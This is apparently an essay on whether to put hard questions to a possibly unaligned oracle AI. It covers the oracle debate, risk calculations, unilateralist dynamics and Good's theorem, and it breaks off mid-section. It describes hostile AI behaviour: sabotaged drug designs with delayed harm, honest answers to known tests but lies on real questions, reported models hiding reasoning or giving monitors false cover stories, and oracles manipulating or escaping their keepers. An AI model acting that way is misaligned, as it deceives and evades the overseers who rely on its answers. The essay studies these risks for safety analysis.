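# Whether to ask an unaligned AI hard questions: weighing dangerous answers against useful ones

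## The question and where it comes from

A research group has an AI system that solves problems the group's scientists cannot. The group does not know whether the system shares its aims, and some members suspect it does not. The system could probably supply a treatment for a disease that kills many people every year, a proof of an old conjecture, or a design for another AI that would be safe to use freely. The group must decide whether to ask for such answers, knowing it would have to read and then rely on work that nobody there could have done.

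AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have argued since at least 2008 about whether to ask an unaligned AI hard questions. An *unaligned* (or "misaligned") AI is one whose aims differ from those of the people using it, or may differ for all they know. The definition includes the uncertain case because a group that cannot tell what its AI is aiming at faces much the same choice as one that knows its AI's aims differ from its own. An *oracle* is an AI that people use only to answer questions, with no other permitted way to act on the world.

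A *catastrophic answer* is one whose reading or use leads to a loss that cannot be undone. A *useful answer* must meet four conditions: it must exist, it must be constructive (supplying the drug, proof or design that was wanted, not only the information that one exists), the people who asked must be able to check it well enough to act on it, and acting on it must make things better. Many answers will be neither useful nor catastrophic, such as a mistaken drug design that wastes a year of a laboratory's work.

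### The oracle idea

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate took place, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. The appeal of the idea is that if a powerful AI is dangerous because of what it might do, one that only talks should be much less dangerous, and its owners can still benefit from what it knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made an early attack on this reasoning in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that people who proposed an oracle to him usually began by saying it would need no goals, since it would only answer questions. He replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. To answer something no human can answer, a system has to choose what to learn, condense its data and pick one good response out of an enormous number of bad ones. A process that can do this is optimising hard, whatever its builders call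 it. Yudkowsky thought people miss this because answering feels effortless to them. Someone who glances at a watch and tells a stranger the time does not notice wanting anything, although the reply relied on a trained brain, a watch bought for the purpose and a wish to be helpful.

A system with a goal may meet it in ways its builders never pictured. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions. He gave more attention to whether an oracle that answers questions as intended would consider what happens after people act on its answer, and care about those consequences as they would. An AI that fully shared human values would foresee any harm and warn the person asking, but an oracle whose goal is only to give an answer has no reason to warn them.

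He also argued against a proposed fix, which was to give the AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world outside its answers. A running computer moves electrons and spins disks, and those movements exert a tiny gravitational pull on everything nearby, which chaotic physics can later amplify. So every option open to the AI, including doing nothing, carries the penalty. Even a tiny unavoidable chance of the penalty makes the rule useless, because any probability above zero multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all options score the same and the rule can't rank them.

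Yudkowsky claimed that building an oracle that behaves as its designers imagine would take much of the work of building an AI with the right values. He did not claim that building an oracle was impossible. In a comment under the essay, he added that he went back to the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might matter, and asked himself how much safety it would add.

Bostrom and two colleagues gave their own estimate four years later. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, went through the available methods of control, among them physical isolation, changes to the AI's motivation, and precautions against an oracle that talks its keepers round. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. They found no method sufficient by itself, although they thought that keeping an oracle contained and accurate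 was a simpler problem than making a general AI safe. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, put both halves of the verdict more bluntly. Oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs", and yet people remain open to traps and manipulation, or may simply come to depend on the thing. (Dependence is worth noticing in that list, since it requires no bad intent on the oracle's part.)

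"Safer" here means that an oracle is safer than the same system left free to act. That comparison helps someone who will run the system anyway and must choose how. But someone who could choose not to ask the question needs to know how asking compares with not asking, and the 2012 conclusion does not settle that.

### The request for safe questions

In January 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Armstrong and Bostrom worked, asked the public to suggest safe questions to ask an Oracle. The request appeared on LessWrong as *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (Armstrong, 2012), and readers could interpret it as narrowly or broadly as they liked.

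The readers first disagreed about what "safe" meant. Several worried more about what the AI might do while computing an answer than about the answer itself. An oracle asked to add one and one might use all the resources it could get to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, to be certain of its answer. One reader proposed that each question limit the AI to 100 kilowatt-hours of energy. Armstrong replied that this is enough to create a new entity, which could then do the work and bring back the answer. Another reader pointed out that energy spreads and never disappears, so it is hard to say what counts as "consumed".

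A commenter called fiddlemath thought all this avoided the point. He asked what you could ask an AI if engineers had proved that nothing leaves the machine except its answers, and nobody assumed that the AI was honest or shared human goals. He thought such a proof would be difficult but easier than proving that the AI has good aims, which would be the reason to build an oracle at all. Later work mostly starts from his version of the question. This version makes an oracle look somewhat safer than it would be, because it leaves out the danger of escape through the hardware, but it isolates the danger that comes through the answers.

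In the most popular comment, a user named FAWS challenged the request itself. FAWS started from the usual reason for fearing hostile AI, which is that someone will eventually build one unless something stops them. A single oracle that refrains from destroying the world would not stop the next laboratory from building an AI that does. If the institute meant to ask the oracle how to stop dangerous AI or how to build a safe one, FAWS agreed that it would be important to learn whether anyone could ask those questions safely. But FAWS asked why other questions would matter, even if the answers saved a few million lives.

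Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, agreed and had a further complaint, which was that a question that is harmless in one set-up could be dangerous in another. The risk also depends on how the builders designed and contained the AI, what background knowledge they gave it, what it is trying to achieve and what people do with the answers.

The objection is strong when a question would expose the whole world to a serious risk for a better battery, but weaker when the question carries almost no risk and the answer could save a few million lives. FAWS in effect treats the danger as large and roughly the same for every question, though Wei Dai's list gives reasons to doubt that it varies so little. The premise about other builders is also open to dispute, and two readers debated it under Yudkowsky's essay. One argued that an AI that only advises has to rely on slow humans to act, so a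 less scrupulous rival would overrun its owners. The other answered that if developers can cooperate on safety at all, they can agree to build only oracles.

FAWS would accept the risk only for questions such as how to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky had singled out that same request. He argued that if an oracle can correctly answer a typed request for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, it must already have solved the problem of good values. If both are right, the questions that might justify the danger are the ones for which a trustworthy answer is hardest to get.

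Seven years later, in *Contest* (2019), Armstrong asked again with a revised standard, offering $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to put to two restricted designs of oracle. When he announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), he judged that the best ideas for one of the designs had the oracle report what humans would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. Wei Dai had supplied the most useful of these ideas. They deliberately ask little of a superhuman mind, so that people would read something close to what they might have written.

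### Held-back models

For most of those years the choice was hypothetical, but it is now practical because developers are getting results from models they have held back from release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that these two leading AI developers each have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and he says he found the proof with the company's model Claude. Mills describes the model as an unreleased research version, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician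 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not say which version Alpöge used and that independent checks of the proof were still running that day. Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports, offering outsiders limited access through products for science, mathematics and business. Such a model would be close to an oracle for outsiders but not for the staff who run it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

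### Hostile, possibly hostile, indifferent

Those reports don't establish that the withheld models are hostile. Much of the argument about whether to ask an unaligned AI hard questions goes wrong because people confuse three situations: an AI that its users know is hostile, one that may be hostile, and one that is indifferent to its users.

A hostile AI can advance its aims by harming or deceiving the people who ask it questions. Asked for a drug, it might design one that passes every trial and does its damage ten years later. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build this assumption into a simple model. The oracle chooses one output from a list. At least one output would eventually lead to its release, which earns it the highest reward available, so it picks that output. They assume the worst deliberately, reasoning that a method that is safe in the hardest case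 will be safe in easier ones. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, reasoned similarly about a genie that its owners do not trust. The model's result follows from its assumptions. It shows what a hostile oracle would do if an output that led to its release were available, but a real decision also depends on how often one is, which the model does not estimate.

The research group from the start of this section has an AI that may be hostile, and evidence can change how likely its members think it is to harm them. One reader in the 2012 thread suggested starting with questions whose answers people already know, since the oracle could never tell a test from a real request. That is a sensible start, but the questions worth the risk are ones nobody has answered, and a very capable system may well recognise which those are. It could then answer every test honestly and lie only on the real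 questions. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, honest answers to known questions should reassure the group less than they would have in 2012.

An indifferent AI doesn't wish anyone harm, but its aim leaves out most of what its users care about. Yudkowsky had this worry about an oracle that gives no thought to the consequences of its answers. If asked for a drug, it might provide one that meets every requirement in the request but ruins something the user forgot to mention. An indifferent oracle can also do damage when it aims only for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that when people read and act on a prediction, the oracle may be able to make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. For example, a forecast that a share will rise can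 lead investors to buy it, which pushes up its price.

Precautions work better against an indifferent AI than a hostile one. An indifferent AI exploits a gap in a request when doing so makes its task easier, so a more careful request removes much of the danger. A hostile AI searches for gaps, and a single remaining one may be enough for it to cause harm. Users often cannot tell from a single answer which kind of AI they are dealing with, because a drug with a delayed side effect looks the same whether the AI planned the effect or never considered it.

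## The expected value of asking

The research group has to decide without knowing which kind of AI it has. Expected value is the usual tool for such choices. To calculate it, the group multiplies what each outcome is worth by its probability and adds up the results.

Let d be the probability that asking leads to catastrophe, and u the probability of a useful answer if it does not. Let B be the gain from a useful answer and L the loss from a catastrophe, both measured against not asking. An answer that is neither useful nor catastrophic leaves the group roughly where it was, so it counts as zero.

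Catastrophe has probability d and costs L. A useful answer has probability (1 − d)u, since the group must first avoid the catastrophe, and it brings B. The group should therefore ask only if

(1 − d)uB > dL

Solving for d gives the largest risk worth taking, uB/(uB + L). Suppose the group wants a drug that would save a million lives, has an even chance of getting a usable design, and fears a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. Then uB is 500,000 lives and the largest tolerable d is about 0.006%, or one in 16,000. This section takes both d and u as given, but evidence about how often AI systems do harm bears on d, and u depends on whether the answer exists and anyone can use it.

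### The baseline

If the danger is human extinction, it is natural to measure benefits and losses as changes in the chance of survival. That chance is s₀ without asking and s₁ after a useful answer. A catastrophe reduces it to zero, so B = s₁ − s₀ and L = s₀.

Suppose two worlds have identical AIs and u is 10% in both. In a fairly safe world, s₀ is 0.9 and a useful answer would raise it to 0.95, so uB is 0.005 and the largest tolerable d is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.55%. In a desperate world, s₀ is 0.1 and a useful answer would raise it to 0.9, so uB is 0.08 and the largest tolerable d is 0.08/0.18, or about 44%.

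Two people can agree on everything about the AI and still disagree about whether to ask. Suppose both put d at 5%, but one thinks the chance of survival without asking is 90% and the other thinks it is 10%. Asking lowers the first person's estimate to about 86% and raises the second's to about 17%. More tests of the AI won't settle their disagreement, because it is about the rest of the world.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind to define catastrophe formally. It compares the "baseline value", which is what people get if nobody deploys the AI, with the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. In the paper's examples, people have already changed the world to their benefit, and a catastrophe consists of the AI undoing those benefits. On this view, people who are already better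 off have more to lose by asking, which is why so little risk is acceptable in the fairly safe world.

However, a bleak baseline is easy to abuse. Nobody can check s₀ the way engineers can check a program, and the people who estimate it are often the people who want to ask. A company can also help create the emergency it cites. If each of five companies expects the other four to take reckless risks, each has a low s₀ and a reason to take those risks first. A hostile AI that benefits from being consulted may also have a reason to make people's situation look hopeless, and its earlier forecasts may have shaped their estimate.

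The argument for asking also depends on how much a useful answer would help, not only on how bad the outlook is, because the formula uses the ratio of s₁ to s₀. In the desperate example that ratio is nine, which assumes that a single answer would rescue a world that was almost certainly lost. If a useful answer would raise survival only from 10% to 15%, the largest tolerable d falls from 44% to under 5%. Anyone who argues from desperation needs to explain why one answer would change so much. The answers to most questions would not, as FAWS objected in 2012.

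People who expect disaster may also put less effort into preventing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people whose impatience comes partly from their own mortality and partly from the risk of human extinction. If everyone may be gone soon, it is better to consume early, so acknowledging the risk, in the words of the subtitle, "reduces the incentive to prevent it". A group that has given up on the baseline may likewise neglect ways to improve it without the AI.

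### Asking more than once

Few groups would stop at one question. If each of 100 questions carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A committee that approves questions one at a time can therefore accept a very large total risk, even if the risk from each question seems small.

The total is much lower if the group stops as soon as it has what it wants. On each attempt, catastrophe has probability d, a useful answer has probability (1 − d)u, and otherwise the group tries again. The useful answer comes first with probability

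(1 − d)u / (d + (1 − d)u)

With d at 1% and u at 10%, the useful answer comes first about 91% of the time, and the group can expect to ask about nine times. If u is only 1%, the useful answer comes first about half the time.

If d and u stay the same at every attempt, asking until a useful or dangerous answer arrives is worthwhile exactly when asking once is. The group ends up with s₁ if the useful answer comes first and with nothing otherwise, so this policy beats not asking when the probability above, multiplied by s₁, exceeds s₀. That condition rearranges to the original inequality. After a useful answer, though, the group has more to lose. People in the desperate world who rightly accepted a 20% risk to get from 0.1 to 0.9 would be wrong to accept even a 1% risk to get from 0.9 to 0.95 at the same u.

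The risks of asking an unaligned AI different questions are probably correlated, though the analysis above treats them as independent. Much of the uncertainty is about whether the system is hostile, and it is either hostile on every question or on none. The table shows three situations in which the first question carries the same 1% risk.

| Source of the risk | First question | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
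| Every question carries a separate 1% risk | 1% | 63% |
| 10% chance that the AI is hostile; if it is, each question carries a 10% risk | 1% | 10% |
| 1% chance that the AI is hostile; if it is, it strikes at the first question | 1% | 1% |

If only a hostile AI causes catastrophes, the total risk cannot exceed the chance that the AI is hostile, however many questions people ask. A series of questions can therefore be worth the risk even when a single question is not. In the fairly safe world, a single question with a 1% risk was not worth asking, since the limit was 0.55%. But if that 1% is the whole chance that the AI is hostile, the group runs the risk once and can then keep asking until it gets a useful answer. Its chance of survival is then about 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, compared with a baseline of 90%. With such a series, the group could accept up to about a 5% chance that the AI is hostile.

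Harmless answers are also evidence that the AI isn't hostile. In the table's middle row, ten answers without a catastrophe lower the chance of hostility from 10% to under 4%, and the risk of the next question falls from 1% to under 0.4%. That calculation assumes that a hostile AI strikes at random and that any harm shows up at once. If the AI saves its attack for an important question, or the damage is delayed, the group learns little from the ten answers.

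The usefulness of answers can also be correlated across attempts, which makes persistence dangerous. Suppose a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and each attempt at a solvable problem has a 20% chance of success. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of success. But if each attempt also carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, a group that never gives up gets a useful answer first only about 48% of the time, compared with 91% when attempts succeed independently, because it keeps asking about an unsolvable problem until a catastrophe occurs. After ten failures, the chance that a solution exists has dropped to about 10%. The group would do better to decide in advance how many failures to accept before stopping.

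### When the estimate of d is wrong

The group's figure for d will come from some argument, perhaps that the machine is sealed and that nobody will act on an answer without checking it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The real probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

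In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the flaw exists. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's.

Their evidence about flaws comes from science and engineering. One estimate they cite suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the danger of one type of disaster below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing. The collider had been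 running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a world that had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of such experiments, gives a more extreme example. In a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. No chain of human reasoning is reliable to one part in 10⁴⁰, so such a figure mostly reflects confidence that the argument contains no mistake.

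An unaligned AI makes the problem worse. Suppose engineers argue that a sealed oracle carries a one in a million risk. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, then d is about 1%. That is still acceptable in the desperate world but almost twice the limit in the fairly safe one. The 20% might seem high by the standards of physics, but a hostile AI, unlike a particle, may look for gaps in the safety argument. The same flaw would apply to every question asked under that argument, so further questions do not test it independently.

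Ord and his colleagues note that the correction matters when the stated risk is very low. If someone already puts d at 10%, a small allowance for error might make it 10.001%. They suggest that a second, independent argument for safety can reduce the remaining doubt, and that a separate team should try to find flaws in the first. They also apply their method to their own work and note that even with a 90% chance that their approach is wrong, the one in a billion estimate should rise about a hundredfold.

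For an AI that may be hostile, d will more often be a judgement than the result of a calculation. People tend to report their middle guess, but the rule uses the average, which can be several times as large. If someone thinks the risk could equally well be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, their middle guess is 1% but the average is 3.7%.

### The most optimistic group asks

The analysis so far assumes that one group decides whether to ask. If several groups have AI systems of similar ability, one group asking may be enough to cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people in this position will act too often. Each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the action still goes ahead when just one person's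 error is large enough to make their estimate positive.

In the model, the agents are unselfish and unbiased on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it positive. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about half with four agents and, by the same formula, 82% with ten.

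The first group to ask a dangerous question will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate of d, the highest estimate of u or the bleakest view of the baseline. This is another reason to distrust bleak baselines, because the most pessimistic forecaster sets the policy for everyone.

One remedy is for the groups to share their evidence, though this is awkward when the evidence is dangerous. Another is for each group to assume it is the most optimistic and recalculate. In a version of the model where the values of possible actions vary as much as the errors do, the estimate each agent should require before acting is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. A group may also let a vote or an existing institution decide, even when it disagrees with the decision. Bostrom and colleagues mention the American microbiologists who in 1974 suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on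 guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year. Bostrom and colleagues also recognise that it is difficult to decide who gets to vote, since an action may affect millions of people who could never have taken it themselves.

Bostrom and his colleagues raise the best-known objection to their advice themselves. If people in the past had followed it, much progress might not have happened, because dissidents and whistleblowers often acted against nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to the documents. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case mainly on this concession. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse happened to correct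 for it.

The historical record is in any case a poor guide to catastrophic answers. Societies could repair most of the damage when a dissident was wrong, and if someone acting alone had wiped out humanity, no one would be left to record it. The objection is much stronger for questions whose worst outcome is a wasted year.

### How much risk is worth how much gain

In the two worlds above, every benefit and harm was a change in the chance of survival. But many of the answers people hope for would mainly make them richer or healthier, and then someone must decide how much extinction risk those gains are worth.

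In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models this tradeoff as a society's choice of how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. The society should therefore use the AI if the yearly risk is 1%, which makes the ratio 10, but should never start if the risk is 2%, which makes it 5.

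How long the society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. The society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the society stops after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% total risk of extinction.

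With γ at 2 and Jones's figures, present well-being is 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7, so even an AI that delivered infinite consumption overnight would justify only a modest risk. Jones tested this in a second model with a single, immediate risk of extinction and found that the largest tolerable risks were as follows.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
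|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

"Longer lives" means that the AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This makes such a difference because the benefit of longer life is not capped the way the benefit of consumption is. People accept a risk of dying in exchange for a lower death rate, so the risk and the benefit are measured in the same units.

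Jones's figures assume that the AI is certain to bring the benefit if it doesn't kill everyone. A group asking a hard question can't assume that. If the chance of a useful answer is only 10%, the 4.9% in the table falls to about 0.5%, and the 29% to about 4%. Jones says that his models are meant to show what the answer depends on, and that he made up the yearly risks. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

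Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates a far higher limit on acceptable risk. He considers only people now alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If a safe superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds when x is below about 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since most people now alive will die within decades without superintelligence.

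This is the rule for asking with u set to 1. With u at 10% and the same lifespans, the limit is still about 77%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 33% when success is otherwise certain and under 5% when u is 10%. Much of the result therefore depends on the 1,400-year lifespan. Bostrom also tried a version in which extra years gradually lose value. This changed his results only somewhat, but he used a mild degree of curvature (0.26) from health economics. Applied directly to lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, that curvature lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

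The answer also depends heavily on whether future generations count. They would lose everything in an extinction, but Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising extinction risk, but had set it aside to limit the length. In the forum discussion, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view all things considered. Jones found that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the tolerable risk. If the AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls towards zero, since the whole future is at stake. If it also lengthens lives, the tolerable risk can rise above 90%, because all the future people would live longer as well.

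*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much a planner would pay to remove the danger. In one case, the extinction risk grows over time but never exceeds 0.000001, and the planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner is patient and AI makes growth fast. Faster growth also increases what would be lost, so anyone arguing from enormous benefits has to include that larger loss in L.

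#### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The rule has a weakness when gains have no limit. Suppose an AI offers a one in a billion chance of something worth a trillion times as much as the present world. The expected gain is a thousand times the value of the present world, so under the rule the question is worth asking at almost any d. The same problem arises in Jones's model when γ is 1 or lower. Society would then accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, a result he calls "unappealing".

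Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers it as an objection to worrying about AI, since a large enough imagined disaster could justify prohibiting nearly anything. The paper replies that people who warn about AI claim probabilities that are far from tiny. That reply defends the warnings, but it doesn't justify asking a dangerous question for a one in a billion chance of a huge benefit. An unaligned AI may even act as the mugger, because it can describe a reward large enough to persuade its users.

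Measuring gains as increases in the chance of survival removes the problem, because no answer can raise that chance above 100%. In the fairly safe world, where d is 1%, asking would be worthwhile only if u were above 9%, even if a useful answer made survival certain. A ceiling on well-being like the one in Jones's model has a similar effect. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and a person who sincerely believes in vast future benefits will think it too low.

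### Waiting until d is lower

The inequality compares asking now with never asking. Often the group could also ask later, after more work on safety. In the desperate world with d at 20%, asking now gives a survival chance of 14.4%, compared with the baseline of 10%. If a year of work would halve d, asking after that year would give 16.2%. Waiting is better unless the year's delay lowers the group's chance of survival by more than about a ninth.

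Bostrom's paper works out this trade for launching superintelligence, which has a much larger prize than one answer but the same structure. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

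or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), at which point another year of safety work saves fewer expected years of life than the delay costs.

With an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is just under 19%. If the risk halves each year, the wait is under four years and the remaining risk is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, there is no reason to wait, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. Long waits make sense in this model only when the initial risk is high and progress is neither fast nor very slow.

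Bostrom expects progress to be uneven, since researchers can learn most about a system once it exists. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. On his account, waiting is most useful when a group already has a powerful model it hasn't released.

The decision-maker could use a delay to test the AI. In one of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker initially considers risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 per cent equally likely, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The average risk starts at 50%. A single pass lowers it to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to proceed, rather than fix a date in advance. This only works if dangerous systems fail more tests, and a hostile AI may not.

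Calculations of this kind are also easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden added a notice to the post explaining that a programming error had affected the table of optimal pauses and that, with the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile in some cases. Ord and his colleagues had warned about ordinary calculation errors like this one.

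Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to lower d. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses ordinary valuations of life to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the danger from AI was justified in most of the cases he considered, even giving no weight to future generations. A group that finds d too high might therefore do better to invest in lowering it than to give up on the question.

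Others would wait much longer than Bostrom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that the world would forgo beneficial AI and that enforcement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but considers that risk lower than on the current path. Bostrom worries more that a pause could drive the work to less careful developers or become permanent by default. Faster computers might also accumulate during the pause and make the eventual advance more abrupt.

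A company acting alone can't wait as long as it could under a treaty. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He puts the current lead, whoever holds it, at a small number of months. Once the lead is gone, the decision falls to whichever developer is most willing to ask.

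## Why being free to ignore an answer does not make it safe

The rule for asking depends on d, the probability that asking leads to catastrophe. Someone might object that d is zero if the AI can only produce text, because nobody has to believe an answer or act on it, and a group that dislikes what it reads can delete the file. On this view, a bad answer leaves the group no worse off than before it asked.

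A well-known theorem seems to support the objection, but people reading the answers of a stronger mind may not meet its conditions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can get evidence without giving anything up should never expect to do worse by looking at it before deciding.

### Good's theorem

Suppose a group must choose one of several acts and can first see the result of an experiment at no cost. For each act a and each possible result e, let g(e, a) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a given e, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the group. Adding g(e, a) over all the results gives the expected utility of committing to a now. The theorem is that

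Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a)

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever the result, the group can still choose the act that was best without the experiment, and it will switch only to something better. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much, on average, as choosing now. Skyrms gives this proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and adds that looking is strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change the decision.

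For example, suppose an AI proposes a design for a machine. Building it is worth 10 if the design is sound and −100 if the AI has sabotaged it, while not building is worth 0. Building is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 10/110, or about 9%. A group that puts the chance at 5% expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from building. A free inspection that always detected sabotage would raise this to 9.5, because the group would then build only sound designs. A useless inspection would leave it at 4.5.

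Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses a geometric version. The expected utility of any single act is a straight line when plotted against the probability of sabotage. A group that always picks the best act moves along the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. Evidence may push the probability up or down, but the average of the possible new probabilities must equal the old one. Spreading the probability out around its starting point can therefore raise the average height on the curve but cannot lower it.

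Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for learning that is less definite than a laboratory result, such as thinking a subject over, as long as the person expects any change in their beliefs to be legitimate. It would therefore cover reading a long argument by an AI, if the reader trusted the process in advance.

That trust is one of several conditions. The theorem also assumes that getting the evidence doesn't change the thing it is about. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Another assumption is that people are certain they will update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks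 the worst option. Neither should want the free evidence. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

### Evidence from someone with an aim

Unlike a laboratory experiment, an unaligned AI may choose its answers to influence what people do with them. Economists were studying this problem long before capable AI existed. In the basic model of what they call cheap talk, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and can send any message, true or false, at no cost. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

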